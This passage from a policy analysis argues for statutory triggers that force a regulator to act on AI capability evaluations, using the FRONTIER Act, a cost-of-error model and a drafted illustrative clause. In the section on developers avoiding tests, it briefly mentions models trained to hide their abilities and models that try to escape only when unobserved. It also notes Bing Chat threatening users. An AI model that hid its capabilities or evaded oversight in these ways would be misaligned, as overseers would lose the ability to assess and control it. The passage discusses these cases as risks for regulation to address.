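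The law did have some influence. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for more than three weeks after Trump had promised not to enforce the ban, presumably because the fines were so large. The threat of enforcement probably also helped lead to the eventual sale.

Private enforcement could have changed the outcome if Congress had allowed it. Meta and Snap compete with TikTok for advertising, so they could probably have shown lost revenue, and Bondi could not have waived their claims. They might still have hesitated to defy a president who regulates them. A law that lets private parties sue over their own losses is much safer constitutionally than one that lets them collect fines owed to the government, because *Slaughter* treats suing on behalf of the United States as part of the president's power.

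State enforcement looks more promising. Federal laws on children's online privacy and telemarketing already let state attorneys general sue. If the TikTok law had done the same, at least one state would very likely have sued Apple and Google. Montana had passed its own TikTok ban in 2023, though a federal judge blocked it. The Department of Justice promised to defend the Attorney General's "exclusive authority" in court, but the Attorney General had that authority only because Congress had written it into the law. State lawsuits would probably have kept the app out of the stores until ByteDance sold it or Congress changed the law under pressure from TikTok users.

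The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers over violations. But a state could not enforce a suspension that the Secretary of Commerce had never ordered. An AI statute should therefore impose the most important safeguards on developers directly, and let others enforce them:

> A developer that fails to apply the safeguards this section requires is liable to any person the failure injures. The attorney general of any State may sue to make the developer comply. No federal official may waive these claims.

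Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress can invite states to enforce a federal law but cannot order them to, so the clause provides that a state "may" sue.

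## Is it wise to bind regulators before the evidence is settled?

Binding a regulator early makes sense when the required action is mild and easy to reverse and the harm it might prevent is severe and permanent. It is much harder to justify when a mistaken restriction could stay in force for a long time. The case for acting early is stronger for tests and disclosure than for restrictions, and many people who want more evidence before strict rules are adopted accept early testing and disclosure requirements.

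The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to those risks.

### The case for waiting

An early rule may measure the wrong thing. Legislators chose training compute as a threshold because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. Developers then found they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) attributes much of the progress in the months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to this method.

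Rules can also grow far beyond their original purpose. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a LawAI paper, gives the example of a 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. By 2014 the average study took 1,675 days. The paper also cites an estimate that special quality rules account for 23% of what nuclear plants pay for concrete and 41% of what they pay for steel.

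Such costs hurt small firms most, because large companies can spread them over more revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found Europe's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store. The burden on small firms is a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, than it would be to a law that covered any model with a dangerous capability, whatever the size of its developer.

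Agencies also have honest reasons to delay decisions. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of "Not Now"*, point out that limited resources force an agency to set priorities, often based on its own view of what matters most. *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later*, a Law & Liberty commentary on their work, adds lack of information as another good reason.

A trigger written in 2027 overrides the priorities of an official in 2030, who will know far more about AI than the legislators did. Suppose that in the same week, the official learns of an ongoing cyberattack and a doubtful result on a biology test. If the law sets a deadline only for responding to the test result, staff may have to work on that even though the cyberattack is more urgent. This is probably the best argument against triggers, because it applies even when the regulator is competent and sincere.

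Some skeptics doubt that anyone can estimate the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argues against waiting, quotes several of them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is meaningless to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate it. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is worth measuring, and Bommasani and colleagues also recommend doing so. But if legislators must know it before they pass any new law, they may wait a long time for evidence that nobody has a duty to produce.

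### The case for binding

A regulator that delays a decision about a model already on the market is choosing to leave the model there for now. That may be the right choice, but the public bears the risk during the delay.

The companies that gain from delay often hold the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI developers of the same motives and note that many have published safety frameworks.

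A company can keep useful evidence from the public without lying. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, according to Casper and colleagues. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may help an opponent in court. Companies may therefore never record some of the evidence unless the law requires them to document dangers.

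A record without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986 helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. A regulator that waited for an AI disaster before acting would be relying on the same kind of record.

Casper and colleagues' most pointed charge is that industries have used demands for proof to stall regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels. They print three unattributed quotations calling for better evidence and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but an honest person facing weak evidence would use much the same words, and Casper and colleagues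 warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp. A trigger limits delay whether or not the people asking for evidence are sincere, so a drafter doesn't have to judge their motives.

Some researchers also fear that companies gain control over regulators by burying them in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control the evidence.

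Their result weakens the fear of flooding but not the fear of withholding, because they counted citations and could not see test results that a company kept to itself. Comments also do not show what companies tell officials in private meetings, like those the EPA held on formaldehyde.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge and usually cost much less.

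The paper's 15 proposals include registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None would take a model off the market. The paper is therefore good support for a duty to test models now, but only limited support for a duty to restrict them on thin evidence.

The California report, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, recommends much the same thing. It endorses no particular bill but favors public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Several of its contributors had argued the other side in 2024, when they helped write an article saying that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposals unworkably vague and complained that five of its seventeen authors had not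 disclosed ties to industry. The article later added a notice that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

Bommasani and colleagues also count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The comparison is somewhat weak, since physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands AI models. What happened while they were finishing their report is more persuasive. Between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections.

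*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes a similar compromise called adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise their controls. It rejects broad restrictions based on speculation alone.

These proposals leave the same gap, because they would improve the evidence without requiring anyone to act on it. The EPA had a cancer study of formaldehyde and still declined to act. A duty to act that is triggered by test results would close the gap. It should begin as soon as tests demonstrate the capability, even if the developer has not released the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists.

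### Rules that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, suggest another compromise called an automatability trigger. A rule could take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. This trigger depends on the cost of compliance, whereas the other triggers in this reference depend on signs of danger.

They illustrate it with a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. The law would cover a model if its training compute cost more than $10 million and if it could either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost of doing so by 50%, compared with using the internet alone. Checking this relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce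 determined that an automated system could do the checking. The system would have to meet these conditions, with numbers that legislators could change:

- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those that it does.
- Every company subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It summarizes its analysis in a form that a person can easily review.

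The accuracy condition would be very hard to verify. Even if the system caught every model it was tested on, the tester would need about 300 models already known to be dangerous to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, because a system that missed exactly 1% would still have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. No such collection exists, so the tester would have to use models with harmless stand-in skills, and a Secretary could always question whether the results carried over to dangerous models.

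A reluctant Secretary might not even need that excuse, because the sample clause leaves the determination to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to look for a suitable system.

O'Keefe and Frazier admit that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the compliance tools, in which case the rule would start too late. They also warn that a malicious developer could use an automated checker to train a model to engineer pathogens. Automation can't reduce the cost of a compulsory waiting period, so the idea suits monitoring, incident reports and routine testing much better than duties to restrict a model, where the main cost is lost use and sales.

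The prospect of such a law would encourage software companies to build compliance tools, as O'Keefe and Frazier point out. But the leading AI developers may be best placed to build them, and by doing so they would bring the law into force against themselves. A fixed date would help with both problems:

> The testing duties in this Act take effect one month after the Secretary finds that an automated system meets the conditions in this section, or on January 1, 2029, whichever comes first.

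The Secretary could then delay the duties only until 2029, and developers would want a cheap tool ready by that date.

### What each mistake costs

Economists have tried to compare the cost of acting on climate change with the cost of waiting. The British government's Stern Review, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of the world's annual output and the cost of inaction at 5% to 20%. There are no comparable figures for a dangerous AI model, but invented ones can show what the choice between acting and waiting depends on.

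Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a new model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and a decisive test will take 90 days. The regulator can restrict the model in the meantime or leave it on sale.

A 90-day restriction costs $500 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers. If the model is harmless, all of that is wasted. If the model is dangerous and stays on sale, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it during the 90 days for an attack that does $500 billion in damage, including a value for the lives lost. The expected damage is $5 billion, and subtracting the $500 million saved by not restricting the model makes the net cost of delaying the restriction $4.5 billion.

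Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected costs of the two mistakes are:

- Needless restriction: (1 − *p*) × $0.5 billion
- Harmful delay: *p* × $4.5 billion

The expected costs of the two mistakes are equal, at $450 million each, when *p* = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.5), which is 10%. If the model is more likely than that to be dangerous, forcing the regulator to restrict it has the lower expected cost. At 30%, for example, the expected cost of delay is $1.35 billion, against $350 million for a needless restriction.

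The break-even probability moves a great deal when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Cost of restricting a harmless model | Net cost of delay if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| The regulator can clear a harmless model after 9 days | $0.05 billion | $4.5 billion | 1.1% |
| A needless restriction drags on for a year | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | 31% |
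| The restriction prevents only half of the attacks | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| People can undo four fifths of the damage | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 50% |
| The developer publishes the weights during the delay | $0.5 billion | $90.5 billion | 0.5% |

The last row shows the effect of an irreversible step. Once people have downloaded the weights, a restriction at the end of the 90 days comes too late. If the 1% chance of an attack recurs every 90 days for five years, the chance of at least one attack is about 18%, and the expected damage is about $91 billion. Even a small suspicion would then justify a temporary ban on publishing the weights. If people could instead repair most of the damage, the regulator could wait until the model was about as likely to be dangerous as not.

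A restriction can also be worthwhile when most alarms are false, as they often will be with imperfect evaluations. In the original example, if only 26% of a test's alarms were correct, each alarm would justify a 90-day restriction but not one likely to last a year.

The 1% chance of an attack is the least well-supported number here, and testing the model can't improve the estimate. If the true figure were 0.1%, the expected damage would equal the cost of the restriction, and restricting the model would break even only if it were certain to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a serious one for anyone who claims to have calculated the right answer for a particular model.

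A drafter can still use the comparison even though nobody can control how likely an attack is, because a statute can set how quickly a developer gets a mistaken restriction lifted. In the example, cutting the wait from 90 days to 9 lowers the break-even probability from 10% to about 1%. A right to a fast retest may therefore do more to justify an early trigger than another year of debate about the probability of disaster.

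### Who should bear the risk of error?

Many of the disagreements are about facts, including how often models have dangerous capabilities, how many would-be attackers could use them, whether a restriction works when similar models are available abroad, and how fast compliance will get cheaper. Experience should narrow some of these disputes. It may also show whether legislatures fix outdated AI rules or leave them in place for decades.

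Two people could accept every number in the example and still disagree about what to do, because the calculation treats a dollar of lost sales as equal to a dollar of damage from an attack. One might object that the victims of an attack, unlike the developer and its customers, did not choose to use the model. The other might think it unfair to make a developer pay for crimes that strangers may never commit. Requiring strong evidence before any restriction is also a value judgment, because the public bears the risk until the evidence arrives.

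The developer would weigh the risk differently from society, because a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, however large the damage. It would treat a 1% chance of ruin as an expected loss of $500 million, which is no more than the restriction would cost. So even if it knew the model was dangerous, it would gain nothing financially by withdrawing it. An official may be biased the other way, since the public would blame the regulator for an attack but might never notice the benefits lost to a needless restriction. Developers also fear political abuse, which gives them another reason to distrust the official's judgment.

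A legislature could separate the question of safety from that of fairness by compensating developers for restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. Taxpayers would pay for false alarms, which seems reasonable if the public gets the protection. But a fully compensated developer would have less reason to hand over evidence that could clear its model, so the payment should cover only part of the loss and stop if the developer delays the tests.

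## What would a complete clause look like, and how could it fail?

A complete clause would name the report that starts the regulator's duty, require safeguards when doubt remains, and put fixed safeguards into force if the regulator misses its deadline. It would work well against a regulator that calls the evidence inconclusive, but it would do nothing about a danger the evaluator missed, and a determined president could still weaken it. The FRONTIER Act would need only a few new sentences to make the Secretary of Commerce respond to an evaluator's warning.

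Published proposals contain some of the parts of a complete clause. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combines permits based on private audits with emergency powers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists facts that would let an agency seek to restrict a model, including an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. But it says the agency "may" act, so the agency could still do nothing.

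OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes a deadline and a default that favors the developer. If the government's testing office did not finish an evaluation on time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the office was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would help an office that needs more time, but an office reluctant to finish the evaluation could let the extension run out too.

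### An illustrative clause

This clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> (1) TRIGGER.—The Secretary's duties begin when an independent evaluator, whom the Secretary has assigned by lot, reports that a frontier model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, or that the evaluator cannot rule this out. If the developer withholds access, the evaluator shall report that it cannot rule this out.

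The Secretary cannot avoid the duty by declining to look for a danger, because the duty begins when the report arrives.

> (2) EVIDENCE.—The Secretary shall decide using the best capability evaluations available on the day the decision is due. Help is substantial if the model at least doubles the share of untrained people who complete a harmless stand-in task.

This prevents the Secretary from waiting for better tests or inventing a convenient meaning for "substantial".

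> (3) DUTY TO DECIDE.—Within 30 days after receiving the report, the Secretary shall publish, with reasons, a determination that the evaluations rule out such help or a determination that they do not.

A Secretary who is unsure can no longer leave the question open, because evaluations that leave real doubt have not ruled out the danger.

> (4) PERMITTED REASONS.—If the evaluations do not rule out such help, the Secretary may decline to issue a rule only if the developer has withdrawn the model. The Secretary may not decline because of cost, voluntary commitments, other work, the availability of foreign models or the need for further study.

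This rules out the policy excuses the EPA gave in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It also rules out the exception for agencies busy with other work, which left endangered species waiting for protection.

> (5) DEADLINE.—The Secretary shall publish a proposed rule with that determination and issue the final rule within 120 days after receiving the report, whether or not any other office has finished reviewing it. The rule shall cover the model, any model derived from it and any model at least as capable of giving such help. It shall require each safeguard in paragraph (6), or a substitute that tests show works at least as well.

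The fixed date prevents open-ended delay, including delay by White House reviewers, and the minimum contents make it harder to meet the date with a weak rule.

> (6) DEFAULT.—If the Secretary has neither issued the rule by the deadline nor determined that the evaluations rule out such help, then from the next day the developer shall offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, block requests for help with biological weapons, and keep the model's weights secure and unpublished.

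This removes companies' reason to prolong a delay.

> (7) EXPIRY AND REVIEW.—A second evaluator shall retest the model by day 300, or within 30 days after the developer first asks. If the retest rules out such help, all duties under this section end for that model 14 days later, unless the Secretary publishes reasons for continuing them. Otherwise they continue, and an evaluator shall retest the model every 180 days.

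This guards against a permanent restriction based on a faulty test, and against a default that lapses because the Secretary does nothing.

> (8) SUITS.—The attorney general of any State, or any person injured by a violation, may sue the Secretary for missing a deadline or the developer for failing to apply the safeguards. The court shall order the Secretary to make an overdue decision within 14 days. No federal official may waive a claim against the developer.

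Others can then enforce the safeguards if the federal government refuses to, which was missing from the TikTok law.

> (9) FUNDING.—The Secretary shall charge developers of frontier models fees that cover the cost of this section, and may spend the fees without further appropriation.

A court order achieves little if the agency runs out of money, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did over Yucca Mountain.

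### Choices of wording

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel usually states the main rule first, then the exceptions, and puts definitions near the end. Its lawyers would probably move the duty to decide to the start of the clause. They also prefer "may not" to "shall not" for a prohibition.

Even "shall" can leave room for discretion if the text doesn't specify a consequence for noncompliance. *The Many Misuses of Shall* (Kimble, 2022) quotes a Maryland court that read a rule with "shall" as mandatory but left the trial judge some choice about whether to dismiss the case, because the rule named no penalty for breaking it. Paragraph (6) therefore specifies the consequence of a missed deadline.

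"Must" can cause a different problem. The Texas Government Code's *Section 311.016. "May," "Shall," "Must," Etc* (2019) provides that "shall" imposes a duty and "must" creates a condition precedent, something that has to happen first. If the clause said the report "must describe every test", a Secretary could argue that a report with one test missing never started the clock. The Texas definitions don't govern federal law, but drafters can easily avoid the argument.

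The funding paragraph uses fees because a law can authorize spending without providing the money. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a law that requires government action already authorizes unlimited spending on it, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. Khan estimates that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for the testing office, and expects the office to be limited more by a shortage of experts than by computing power.

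### The clause on a calendar

Suppose the evaluator's report arrives on March 1, 2028.

| Day | Date | What the clause requires | If the Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The evaluator delivers its report | The deadlines start anyway |
| 30 | March 31 | The Secretary publishes a determination and, if the danger remains possible, a proposed rule | States and injured people can sue |
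| 120 | June 29 | The Secretary issues the final rule | The default takes effect the next day |
| 121 | June 30 | If there is no rule, the developer applies the default safeguards | The safeguards still apply |
| 300 | December 26 | The second evaluator reports on its retest | The safeguards end or continue, depending on the result |

Thirty days is a tight but possible deadline for the Secretary to settle the question. OpenAI took 25 days to settle a similar one about its own model, Astra, and the Secretary would start with an evaluator's report. Finishing the rule on time would be harder, since most rules take one to two years. The clause leaves 90 days between the proposed and final rules, so a 45-day public comment period would leave the Secretary 45 days to respond. This schedule is realistic only because the rule is short and the statute supplies a first draft of the safeguards.

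If the Secretary does nothing, the model stays on sale without new safeguards for 120 days. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of being used in an attack every 90 days, the chance over 120 days is about 1.3%. Starting the default on day 31 would cut that to about 0.3%, but the developer would have much less time to set up identity checks, and the default would take effect even if the Secretary were only one day late. The clause would be safer if, from day 0, it barred the developer from publishing the model's weights, because publication is irreversible.

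### The agency says the evidence is inconclusive

The clause still forces action when the Secretary can't tell whether the model is dangerous. The Secretary has to say that the evaluations do not rule out danger, and must then issue a rule.

The Secretary's one remaining way to avoid acting is to declare the model harmless despite the evaluator's report. A court could reject that conclusion, but the developer would not have to apply new safeguards during the lawsuit. Congress could let the Secretary clear a model only if a second evaluator agreed. In a hypothetical case where tests raised 34 alarms and each second opinion cost $2 million, the total would be $68 million. The requirement would also let a private body veto a federal official's decision, which increases the constitutional risk.

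The clause might also apply too widely. Anthropic's recent experience suggests that evaluators may soon be unable to rule out this danger for almost any leading model. If so, the clause would in effect be a general safeguards law with extra paperwork. That is tolerable while the safeguards are cheap, but it would be simpler to require them of every frontier developer directly.

### The agency issues an empty rule on the last day

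Suppose that on day 120 the Secretary issues a rule telling the developer to follow its own published safety policy. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that under California's law, a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The developer could escape this federal rule just as easily.

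Such a rule would not satisfy paragraph (5), so the default should still start on day 121. But the clause is weak here, because the developer would say it was obeying the Secretary, and a court might need months to decide.

A Secretary could also formally keep all the safeguards but accept a working email address as proof of identity. Congress could prevent this by defining an identity check in the statute, but the definition might become outdated. Leaving the definition to the agency could be worse. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

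Congress could also require the developer to follow the stricter of the rule and the default until a court decides. That would protect the public during the lawsuit, but it would delay the benefits of a rule that replaced a clumsy safeguard with a better one.

### The evaluator was wrong

The clause works fairly well when the alarm is false. A developer that asks for a retest on day 0 should have the result by day 30 and, if it is good, be free of the clause by day 44. If the same fault affects both tests, the developer may face the real but bearable burden of checking customers and blocking biology requests for months.

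The clause fails if the evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, because no duty ever begins. Congress could assign two evaluators to each model and let either one trigger the duty, which would roughly double the fees. If each catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the two together would catch 96% and wrongly flag 19%. In practice they would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

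A dangerous model can also pass a retest by chance and lose its safeguards. If it has a 20% chance of passing each retest, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one out of three. The clause therefore lets the developer request only one early retest. Congress could also require two passes in a row before the safeguards end, though this would keep some harmless models restricted for longer.

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an evaluator can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, but the listed grounds for revocation do not mention false alarms. A cautious evaluator will therefore tend to raise the alarm. That bias is acceptable if an alarm triggers mild safeguards, but it would be a serious problem if an alarm took the model off the market.

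### The developer avoids the test

A developer gains nothing by refusing access, because the evaluator must then report that it cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic likewise proposes letting an agency act when an evaluation is missing or the evaluator had too little time or access. The FRONTIER Act would fine a very large developer for withholding access, but would only require the evaluator to describe the gap in its report.

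A developer could evade the clause by staying just below the computing threshold or by training the model to hide its abilities. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes the same problem with incident reports. A developer can reduce reported escapes by making a model that doesn't try to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching.

Congress could let the Secretary lower the computing threshold, though this would give small developers less certainty. It could also require developers to give evaluators the training records and a version of the model without its safeguards. That version would be especially dangerous if somebody stole it, so the evaluators would need expensive security of their own.

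### A court suspends the default

On day 121, a developer would probably ask a court to suspend the safeguards, arguing that a private evaluator had in effect imposed them. If the court agreed, the default would fail while the suspension lasted. The Secretary would still have a duty to issue the rule, and a state could sue to enforce that duty, but by then the Secretary would have ignored the deadline.

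The FRONTIER Act protects its own emergency orders better, by keeping all but constitutional challenges to a provisional order out of court until a final order follows. Copying that provision would leave a wrongly restricted developer without a judge for months, and it would not stop the constitutional argument, which is the likeliest one. A better addition would be a fallback:

> If a court suspends paragraph (6), the Secretary shall, within 14 days, either order the developer to apply the same safeguards or publish reasons for not doing so.

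This answers the objection to private power because an official makes the decision, but it also gives a reluctant Secretary another chance to refuse.

### The president declines to enforce

The clause is stronger here than the TikTok law was. The safeguards bind the developer directly, so a state could sue even if the Justice Department did nothing.

A president who opposed the law would do better to stop the process earlier, by telling the Secretary to assign no evaluators or to clear every model on day 30. Congress could let developers hire their own evaluators if the Secretary had assigned none within 30 days, but some developers would look for lenient ones. A president could still weaken the clause considerably, because the only remedy for a wrongly cleared model would be a lawsuit over the Secretary's published reasons.

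State enforcement also needs careful wording. Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, a state cannot sue over a violation while the U.S. Attorney General is suing over it. If the state sues first, its case is frozen once the Attorney General sues. This avoids duplicate lawsuits, but an Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and let it drag on. Congress could drop the freeze and send all the lawsuits to one court, which would be less convenient for the states.

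### The smallest changes to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act makes evaluators refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary only "for consideration". The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses the same phrase, so the discretion is probably deliberate. Three changes would turn it into a duty to decide:

> (a) In section 5(p)(1)(B), strike "for consideration of an emergency order under section 8" and insert "for a decision under section 8(a)(4)".
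>
> (b) At the end of section 8(a), insert: "(4) DUTY TO DECIDE.—Not later than 14 days after receiving a referral under section 5(p)(1)(B), the Secretary shall issue a provisional order under subsection (e) or publish a written determination, with reasons, that the frontier model does not present an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral is a sufficient basis for a provisional order."
>
> (c) At the end of section 8(k), insert: "(8) REFUSALS AND DELAY.—The United States District Court for the District of Columbia may review a determination under subsection (a)(4), and shall order the Secretary to make an overdue decision within 7 days."

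The "may" in section 8(a)(1) can stay, because it lets the Secretary act without waiting for a referral. Seven days to answer a warning would suit an imminent danger better than 14. But the sponsors would find it hard to call 14 days unworkable, because the bill already gives the Secretary that long to answer a developer that wants an order lifted.

The Secretary could meet the duty without shutting down a model that hospitals depend on, because the bill allows an order to cover only particular customers, uses or means of access. The bill also allows a provisional order before anyone has prepared a technical assessment, which makes a quick decision more realistic.

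The last sentence of change (b) is for a Secretary who is unsure whether the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill permits a provisional order only after a preliminary determination that it does. Without that last sentence, a Secretary who couldn't honestly make that determination or the opposite one would have no lawful way to comply. Change (c) is needed because the bill's rules on court review cover the Secretary's orders but not refusals to issue them.

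These changes still leave the model unrestricted if the Secretary ignores the deadline. One more sentence in section 8 would add a default:

> If the Secretary misses this deadline, the developer shall, until the Secretary decides, offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked.

The sentence belongs in section 8 because the bill makes that section the only way to impose such restrictions. If Congress put the default elsewhere, a developer could argue that no federal official had the power to enforce it. Congress would also need to set a date for hiring evaluators, or the referrals might never start.
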